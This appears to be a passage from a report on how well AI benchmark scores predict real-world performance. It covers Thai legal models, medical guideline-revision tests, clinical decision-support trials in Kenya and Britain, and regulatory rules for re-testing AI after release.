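Of the individual tests in the index, Humanity's Last Exam came closest to the Thai order of the top eight models, at 0.69, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, was furthest, at 0.14. It makes sense that a test of expert knowledge would track legal work better than a test of computer administration. But the researchers found the closest match by looking through several tests, and with only eight models, one test could fit well by luck. A Thai law firm can reasonably use the index to discard the weakest models, and should compare the rest on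 Thai cases.

### Models trained for Thai or for law

The leaderboard includes nine models trained further on Thai, Southeast Asian or legal text. The researchers compared each with its base model or a close relative. With the search tool, five of the nine beat their reference model by 0.1 to 0.8 points, four did worse, and none came close to the leading commercial models.

The extra training added little knowledge of the law. Answering from memory, two small Thai models, Typhoon-S and Pathumma, scored about half a point above their reference model, Qwen3-8B, but still below 2 points out of 10. SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian adaptation of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, also gained half a point, but it cited almost none of the sections the courts used. The other six models scored level with their reference models or slightly below them.

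The training did affect how often the models used the search tool. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni searched 2.9 times per case on average. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which a Thai company built from it with Thai legal text, never searched. It scored 0.87, the lowest on the leaderboard, compared with Nemotron's 1.45. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of a Chinese model, searched more often than its base model and scored 0.63 points higher, although its recall of the law was slightly worse.

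All the models ran with default settings and the same prompt, so an adapted model might do better with instructions written for it. Er and colleagues found a similar result in Turkish, where most specially adapted models did worse than general ones. For a Thai law firm, "trained on Thai law" in a product description is weak evidence of quality. The firm could ask a few trial questions to see whether the model looks up the statute before it answers.

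## Clinical guidelines: models and tests when recommendations are revised

Professional societies and health agencies publish guidelines on how doctors should diagnose and treat a condition, and replace each one after a committee has weighed new evidence. Some do this every few years, but the US guideline for non-small-cell lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026).

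Doctors also consult reference works that editors update continuously, such as BMJ Best Practice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026) compares the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice's US articles. Editors had revised 283 of them, changing the clinical advice in 140.

In 2025 the two main US heart associations lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which doctors should prescribe drugs for mildly raised blood pressure, from 10% to 7.5%. Under the old guideline, a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% would have been advised only to change his diet and habits. He should now take medication as well, so the gold answer to a 2024 exam question about him would now be outdated.

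Few guideline revisions simply replace one recommendation with another. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, used GPT-5 to extract 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines, and only 73 were replacements. The largest group, 541, added a new recommendation. Another 152 changed a dose or schedule, and 149 changed how strongly the guideline recommended something. A question with one stored answer can test whether a model knows about a replacement, but it can hardly test whether the model knows that "should" has become "may". *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) also points out that tests drawn from licensing exams don't guarantee coverage of any particular guideline.

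### An outdated test can reverse a ranking

MedGUIDE is a 2025 test of decisions about cancer care, based on US guidelines. Experts working with Huang, Quan and colleagues found that 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still matched the current guideline, but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions did.

The researchers then trained copies of a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on current guidance, giving each copy the same material in a different question format. They tested the copies on lung cancer questions from MedGUIDE and lung cancer cases from SEER-Bench, their own test of whether a model can identify the stage of a cancer under current rules.

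| Version of the model | Current lung cancer staging (%) | Outdated lung cancer questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.8 | 32.7 |
| Short answers | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 55.1 | 28.7 |
| Several correct options | 56.5 | 24.7 |
| Matching cases to a shared list of answers | 58.4 | 23.2 |

The two tests rank nine of the ten pairs of versions in opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. Staging a cancer and choosing its treatment are different tasks, and the trained versions score only a few points apart. Still, every trained version scored higher than the original on the current test and lower on the outdated one.

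Commercial models showed a similar conflict. A model that always followed the current guideline would match the gold answer on about 43.8% of the lung cancer questions, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, GPT-5.4 82.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 50.6%. On SEER-Bench as a whole, Claude led with 67.3%, followed by Gemini (65.6%) and GPT-5.4 (65.1%). The high lung cancer scores don't prove that Gemini and GPT-5.4 would give outdated advice in use, because a well-informed model may pick the old recommendation as the closest match when a question no longer offers the current one.

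### TempoMed-Bench

Ordinary tests score outdated advice and invented advice as the same error. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench to distinguish them.

The test was built from a pool of 23,195 papers in the free archive PubMed Central that had "guideline" in the title or were labelled as guidelines. A language model picked out the real guidelines and linked each to earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 series. Where the full text of both versions was available, a model extracted recommendations that had changed. A second model rejected any pair of old and new recommendations that did not concern the same patients and the same decision. The remaining 721 pairs became multiple-choice questions, each offering the current recommendation, the superseded one,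 two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know".

One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with diabetes, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. It asks whether she is obese under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. She is, because her waist measurement confirms excess fat and she has related illnesses. She would not have been under the 2022 version, which defined obesity as a BMI of 25 or more.

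The table shows the share of answers, in percent, for four of the 14 models.

| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

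When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it was nearly always the superseded recommendation. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models but also gave superseded advice least often, because it declined more than a third of the questions. When it chose a recommendation, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. A clinic that regards outdated advice as worse than no advice would rank these models differently from a leaderboard based on accuracy.

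Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear more often in the training text than new ones. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) offer some support in *Facts Fade Fast*. They searched the public training data of one open model for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, and found more mentions of older reviews. In the same study, eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of 512 questions whose answer had changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time.

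Guan and colleagues also tested models on older guidelines by changing the year in each question, so that the superseded option became correct. Knowing the older guidelines matters to a doctor reviewing a past decision. Each model's accuracy was only 25% to 54% of its accuracy on current guidelines. The researchers suspect that training makes models forget old guidance.

A simpler explanation is that models ignore the year and choose whichever option looks most modern. In one published question, about safety checklists in a radiotherapy department, the current recommendation is also the longest and most detailed option. If many questions share this flaw, the scores on current advice are too high. In another experiment, the researchers asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each recommendation was valid. GPT-5's answers changed in the right year for only 3.6% of the revisions, though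 one wrong answer among the 54 for each revision was probably enough to count as a failure.

### Newer models on newly revised advice

The commercial models in TempoMed-Bench date from 2025 or before. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models, the latest of which was Gemini 3.8 Flash. From the 140 articles with changed advice, they generated 630 descriptions of patients for whom the revision matters. A model writes a full plan for the patient, and an LLM judge rates it on a four-point scale, from a major deviation to acceptable. The score is the share of plans rated acceptable.

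The researchers also generated 731 pairs of questions from articles whose US and International editions disagree. The table gives the seven models' average scores, some of which are calculated from differences reported in the paper.

| What the model could use | Newly revised advice (%) | US advice (%) | International advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 70.9 | 69.2 | 58.1 |
| Web search | 75.5 | 68.8 | 62.3 |
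| The correct article | 85.9 | 82.4 | 77.0 |

From memory, the same models averaged 77.4% on 3,200 ordinary patient descriptions, so revised advice was harder for them, although the judge applied a stricter checklist to it. Newer models did better on both sets, which suggests the general test ranks these models correctly even though it overstates how well they handle recent changes. All seven belong to one company's smaller model lines, so the result may not hold when comparing models from different companies.

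Gemini models also wrote the patient descriptions and graded the answers. The grading model's grades matched physicians' exactly on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those plans and did not check it against physicians on the revised or regional questions. Outsiders can't repeat the test because BMJ's licence prevents its release.

### Advice that differs between countries

US guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with diabetes. This includes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The International edition follows British guidance, which offers a statin routinely from a risk of 10%, so a doctor following it would not normally prescribe her one.

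The models scored 11 points lower on the International questions than on the US ones, even though the prompt named the region. They sometimes gave British details, such as the emergency number 999, but applied American thresholds. Web search helped only with the International questions, probably because the models had already learned US practice well. Giving the models the correct edition shrank the gap to 5.4 points.

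Translated tests usually ignore differences between countries' guidelines. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) describes two tests that translate Spanish medical exam questions into four languages and treat the Spanish physicians' answers as correct in all of them. Guidelines can differ even for common diseases. To estimate a patient's risk of a fracture from osteoporosis, US doctors use a tool with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50.

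Tests with written answers have the same problem. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot for women in India lost points on HealthBench, a widely used medical test, for locally appropriate advice. The chatbot's dietary guidance did not match a list of fish sold in the US.

National differences can also change which model ranks first. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) asked models to name the guideline behind a recommendation. GPT-5 beat three Chinese models on guidelines from most countries and organisations, but not on those from mainland China. No model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation.

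Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answer, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The language of a question is a poor guide to the right answer, because a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid or Buenos Aires. A medical assistant therefore needs information about which country's guidance applies, and test developers need to record that country with each gold answer. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates questions that have the same answer everywhere from those whose answer depends on the country.

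### Would looking up the guideline solve the problem?

A hospital may be able to rely less on what a model remembers by connecting it to a library of current guidelines. In the Google results, providing the correct article raised the average score on newly revised advice by 15 points, about three times the gain from web search. But the system still has to find the right guideline and apply it properly.

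Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of search tools for biomedical research, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The largest gain in accuracy was 14.14 percentage points, from 37.7% to 51.9%, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on historical guidelines. On current guidelines, the same combination gained 5.6 points. GPT-5 with Biomni lost 3.15 points on current guidelines, the largest loss, and GPT-4.1 changed by about one point in either direction. With 721 questions, the last three changes could be due to chance.

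The paper attributes the model's failure on one question, about follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour, to conflicting documents. The published search record suggests another cause. The model found the right Spanish guideline but opened only its abstract, which has no advice about follow-up.

Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five articles by title from a library of 354. Its selection included the right article for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of diagnosis questions. On the 3,200 ordinary descriptions, the model scored 83.1% from memory, 88.9% with articles it chose, 92.4% with the correct article and 96.2% with only the relevant section of that article. Whole articles also cover other groups of patients, and the model sometimes applied the wrong part.

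Zeng and colleagues removed the search step by giving 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant passages from the new guideline, then asking for updated advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every relevant part of the revision in only 77.9%.

The last figure exaggerates the danger, since an answer can leave out a detail and still be safe. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from the small Qwen3 model and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Telling that model to prioritise the new guideline cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly increase the share of complete answers. GPT-5 both extracted the revisions and graded the answers, so its misreadings could affect the scores. However, the clinicians found an even larger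 gap than GPT-5 did between recognising a change and applying it fully.

The ranking here also depends on the measure. Among the 11 open models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave clinically correct advice most often but had the third-lowest share of complete answers.

Access to documents can also make a model's answers worse if the documents are out of date. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the superseded article, all seven models did worse than when they answered from memory. Models given the wrong version of a Thai statute also lost points. A hospital that connects a model to its guidelines therefore has to remove old editions promptly. It should also test the complete system, including the search, on recommendations that have changed in its own country in the past year.

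## Medical assistants in use: test scores against results with clinicians and patients

A medical assistant can have the right guideline and still fail to help, because patients leave out symptoms and clinicians ignore warnings. An accurate exam score can therefore be misleading about results in practice. Studies in Britain and Kenya have measured those results directly by comparing people who had an AI assistant with people who did not.

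### Chatbots and the British public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to decide what someone with given symptoms should do. Their study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

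| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

Each model's replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of its conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Users also gave the models incomplete descriptions. Two people who described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain got different advice from the chatbot, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

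Exam questions hide this problem because an expert has already compiled a complete history. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that medical AI tests usually offer a closed set of answers and score all errors equally, although missing an emergency is far worse than sending a healthy person to hospital.

The Oxford researchers checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They gave the models questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores did not predict how well people did. On some topics a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, while the people using it were right less than 20% of the time. The researchers then had language models play the patients, as the customer-service tests do. These simulated users did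 better than real ones, varied less, and poorly predicted where real people would fail.

The participants were not ill. The models date from 2024, so today's chatbots may do better, especially if they ask more follow-up questions. Three models are also too few to show whether exam scores rank models correctly.

### An assistant that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Trained staff may get more out of a model than the public does. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. A green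 tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted the officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

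Test scores played little part in Penda's choice of model. It picked GPT-4o partly for its speed. Reasoning models do better on hard medical questions, but they are slower, and their advice would have come too late to act on. Penda's main safety evidence was an audit of 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool, in which its own staff found no harmful advice.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower, in percent, the error rate was among officers with the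 tool.

| Type of error | First month, doctors' ratings | Main period, doctors' ratings | Main period, GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7 | 31.8 | 46.5 |
| Ordering tests | 13.8 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Treatment | 4.3 | 12.7 | 21.5 |

By the panel's standard, diagnostic errors in the main period fell from about 35% of visits to 29% when officers had the tool, and treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%.

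The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so it is unlikely to have produced these reductions. A bigger concern is that the panel saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where the fullness of the note matters most.

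The last column shows what Penda would have reported if it had relied on an LLM judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with each other, but its ratings showed a much larger reduction in treatment errors than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that, because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, officers may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

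The study did not show that patients got better faster. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and reached about 38% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of good care. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

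OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all the authors but one work for OpenAI or Penda.

### The same model before and after coaching

In the first month, officers with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the tool became very slow when many people used it at once, which testing before the launch had not revealed. Engineers cut the response time to under three seconds. Managers coached officers individually, praised the ones who used the tool well and told each officer how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

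The reduction in treatment errors was about three times as large in the main period as in the first month. Penda used GPT-4o in both periods, so no score for the model could have predicted the change. The size of this change is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% in the first month, 6.8% to 18.3% in the main period) and Penda adjusted the instructions to the model during the first month.

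The benefit came with longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters when other patients are waiting.

### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes as the main measure

A second study began at Penda days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. Three authors work for Penda and also worked on the first study.

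The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants, who did not know which group each patient was in, phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics, which the adjustment accounts for. At one clinic, for instance, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The raw number of failures did not fall, although Michigan Public reported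 "a 23% decrease in treatment failures". The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so it is unclear from the trial whether the tool prevents any treatment failures.

The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. The sample size in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* was based on the hope that the tool would halve failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

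The quality of the notes did improve, as in the first study. Six Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it gives a fairer picture of what a clinic would get from switching it on. The same doctors rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed 57.3%, and the doctors considered the officers' choices about whether to follow them justified in only 28% of cases. Officers ignored or only partly followed much good advice, which testing the model alone would not show.

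### A guideline score of 99% and harmful advice in 8% of visits

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, also led by Agweyu, reviewed the earlier version of Penda's tool. Doctors read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but it contained an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other records, the tool led the officer to remove a risk in the original notes.

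*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that the most common kinds of harmful advice were unsuitable medicines (46.2%) and failure to mention an important alternative diagnosis (31.6%), and that follow-up found no patients harmed. A test that scored only agreement with guidelines would have given this system 99% and missed both problems.

Penda's audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so luck can't explain the difference. Either Penda's staff applied a looser standard than the outside doctors, or the way officers used the tool had changed in the meantime. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, one clinician said the tool sometimes recommended medicines that are not available in Kenya, a problem that a foreign test would probably miss.

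### What tests on written cases showed

Two tests built in the region have since compared models with local clinicians on written cases. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers and had experts rate the answers on a five-point scale. All five models scored higher than Rwandan doctors and nurses, and GPT-4o, the model Penda uses, averaged 4.48. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Kenya, not including GPT-4o, on 507 cases written by nurses. The models scored 4.25 to 4.72 on agreement with guidelines, against 2.86 for the clinicians.

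These results correctly suggest that a model could help clinical officers, but they give little indication of how much. The models in the Kenyan test scored far above the clinicians, while in Penda's clinics the tool cut treatment errors by 13% and had no detectable effect on patients. Part of the models' lead in the test comes from its set-up. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and the clinicians to advise a nurse. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015, so the models had more room to cover everything on the marking scheme.

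The test would not have helped Penda choose among the models either, since their scores mostly overlapped.

### Field results in low-resource languages

The Kenyan results provide little evidence about how the model performs in languages such as Swahili or Gikuyu. Mwaniki and colleagues note that patients and clinicians in Kenya often mix languages, while clinicians write their notes in English. An officer at Penda therefore translates before the model receives any text.

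No study appears to report both a system's test score and its field results in a low-resource language, which is the comparison a buyer would want. Several projects report one or the other.

Rutunda and colleagues tested models on 105 Kinyarwanda questions from health workers in Rwanda, and the four models that produced usable answers scored only 0.15 points lower than in English. The English and Kinyarwanda questions were different, so some of that gap could come from the questions. The health workers also had to record in a quiet place with a working microphone. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, about one in five, under instructions to drop any that were inaudible, incomplete or in the wrong format, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A real advice service would also have to answer people whose recordings had these problems. *Assessing the potential utility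 of large language models* describes a field study of Rwandan community health workers, and PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a trial of a phone line for rural health workers, many of whom have no smartphone or internet access. Neither project appears to have published results.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) provides a different kind of field data, from farming. It describes a WhatsApp adviser that reads soil sensors and tells farmers, for example, that their cotton needs water by the next evening. The researchers measured accuracy and translation quality in bench tests, then ran the system at two sites for 90 days. Farmers soon stopped looking at a dashboard of the same sensor data but used the chatbot almost daily, and some postponed watering or corrected acid soil because of it. This shows that people used the service, but not that its advice was right as often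 in the field as in the bench tests.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that services in English, Hindi and Swahili were fairly easy to build, while those in Gikuyu (Kenya) and Bhojpuri (Bihar, India) remain hard. Even in Hindi, farming terms rare in ordinary conversation cause errors, so a good general score in Hindi would not guarantee good farming advice.

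The closest thing to a comparison comes from *FormBharo*, a Hindi voice agent that fills in forms by phone for a mother-and-child health programme in rural Maharashtra. *FormBharo* (2026) found that the accuracy of the separate parts, such as speech recognition, did not predict how often the system completed a form. One reason may be that errors add up across fields. A system that gets each of ten fields right 95% of the time gets the whole form right only 60% of the time. But a layer of fixed rules also corrected many of the models' mistakes, so small, cheap models could do the job. The finding comes from a test with recorded speech, though, and Hindi has far more text than Gikuyu or Kinyarwanda.

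### Noise, mixed languages, weak connections and cheap phones

Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts*, a May 2026 paper from the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI, argue that a test should cover the whole system that people use, including the microphone, the connection and what happens when something fails. They want separate results for normal, difficult and severe conditions, because an average would hide the difference. The conditions that ordinary tests leave out include:

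- Noisy speech: background noise, people talking over each other, and a phone lying across the room. A useful measure is how often the system has to ask callers to repeat themselves.
- Mixed languages: callers who switch language in the middle of a sentence, and local accents and dialects.
- Weak connections: requests that time out and guideline libraries that have only partly updated. The test should record whether the system admits that it has no answer or makes one up.
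- Cheap phones: the response time for the slowest 5% of requests, on the kind of phone that users own.

Pant and colleagues offer a reporting format but no measurements. They mention, without giving figures, that models that analyse speech and coughs to screen for lung disease in India kept their scores under controlled conditions but were less reliable with real microphones and background noise. They say their framework still has to be tested in pilots.

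*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) examines tools that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Indian consultations are short and noisy, often involve a third person and mix several languages. The researchers found no large public test made from real Indian consultations, although companies already sell the tools. FormBharo's test included noise, but only one disturbance per call, so it doesn't show how the agent performs with a distant microphone in a noisy room. The callers in that test also read scripted answers and never corrected themselves.

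Slow responses almost ruined Penda's first month, even though its clinics are modern and in a capital city. Clinics with worse connections are likely to have more trouble of this kind.

### A weak link and a harmful system are different problems

Test scores can fail to predict both good and bad results. AI Consult reduced errors, though no test score had shown that it would. A widely used American tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's own validation, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients.

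Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 deployments in which good scores did not lead to real usefulness. The collection leaves out deployments where a good score went with a good result, so it can't show how often good scores fail to predict usefulness, although they present the gap as systematic.

The two problems also need different remedies. When a test doesn't predict how a system performs in use, a clinic needs a better test or a trial with its own staff, but it can keep using a system that works. It has to fix or withdraw a system that gives harmful advice, whatever the system's score. The Oxford chatbots are an example of the first problem. They gave people no advantage over a search engine, but nobody in the study was ill, so it can't show that they hurt anyone. Monitoring duties for medical devices address the second problem, but Kenya's regulator ruled that AI Consult fell outside its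 scope.

None of these studies can show whether medical tests rank models correctly, because Penda used a single model and the Oxford study only three. A clinic network could find out by giving different officers different models, which Penda's software allows. Detecting a five-point difference in treatment errors between two models would take about 1,600 rated visits per model, or perhaps 2,400 because visits handled by the same officer tend to be similar. Korom and colleagues had doctors rate 5,666 visits, so a study of that size could compare two models and begin to show whether the one with the higher test score is also the better assistant.

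## Re-testing after release: legal requirements and a worked schedule

A test score or trial result describes one version of a system at one time. Penda Health changed its assistant's instructions and response time within weeks of launch. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and laws and guidelines also change. Anyone who relies on such a system therefore has to measure it again after release. US and EU regulators have written rules for parts of this re-testing, but they let companies choose nearly all the numbers.

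### Change control plans for medical devices in the US

A company that wants to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This is awkward for companies that retrain their software every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave a legal basis to an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes, and the tests each must pass, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

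According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- A description of each planned change, including how often it will happen and whether every device will get it.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

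The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* describes the same four steps in the protocol. Planned changes should be few and specific, and can't give the device a new purpose.

In the testing step, the company must fix its pass criteria in advance and use test data that its developers can't see. It compares the changed device with both the previous version and the original one, because small losses add up. If it compared only with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to three points per update, three updates that each lost two points would all pass, leaving the device six points worse than the one the FDA reviewed. If the change causes the device to fail a test, the company must record the failure and abandon the change.

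The FDA leaves the company to propose how many cases to test, how often, and what score is good enough, and then reviews the proposal. It asks the company how it will choose the sample size, what will trigger a test, and under what conditions it will return to an earlier version, among other questions. The FDA calls the plans "an optional mechanism", so a company can still submit a new application for every change.

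The scheme fits a company that retrains its own model better than one that builds on a commercial language model. The supplier of a commercial model decides when to replace it and what will be different, so the device maker would struggle to describe that change years ahead. A revised clinical guideline is not a change to the device, and the guidance covers this case only in its questions about data, which include how the company will keep its test cases in line with current clinical practice and whether it will remove obsolete ones.

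### Monitoring high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release. These systems include AI in some regulated products and AI for certain sensitive decisions. Under the current text of *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Makers of products that already have a monitoring plan under other EU laws can add the new elements to that plan.

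An amendment passed in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, so some providers may have only three months to use it before their duties begin.

Article 72 sets no frequency, measure or minimum score. Monitoring must be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, and the provider initially decides what that means. Under Article 72, unlike the FDA's scheme, no regulator approves the testing method before the first update.

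Many assistants will fall outside these duties. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, but probably not a chatbot that only explains the rules. Someone who gives up a claim because of a wrong answer loses as much money whether or not the Act covers the system.

### US guidance on monitoring in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026, lists unsolved problems in monitoring AI after release but sets no rules. It is based on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. A White House memo, M-25-21, sets monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

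Practitioners have no agreed way to set a starting score for re-testing or to decide how large a fall should trigger action, and the best interval between tests is an open question. A paper quoted in the report describes correct answers to real users' questions as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants said that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for marked answers. Reading users' conversations raises privacy problems, especially where people mention their health or income.

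### Testing the product as well as the model

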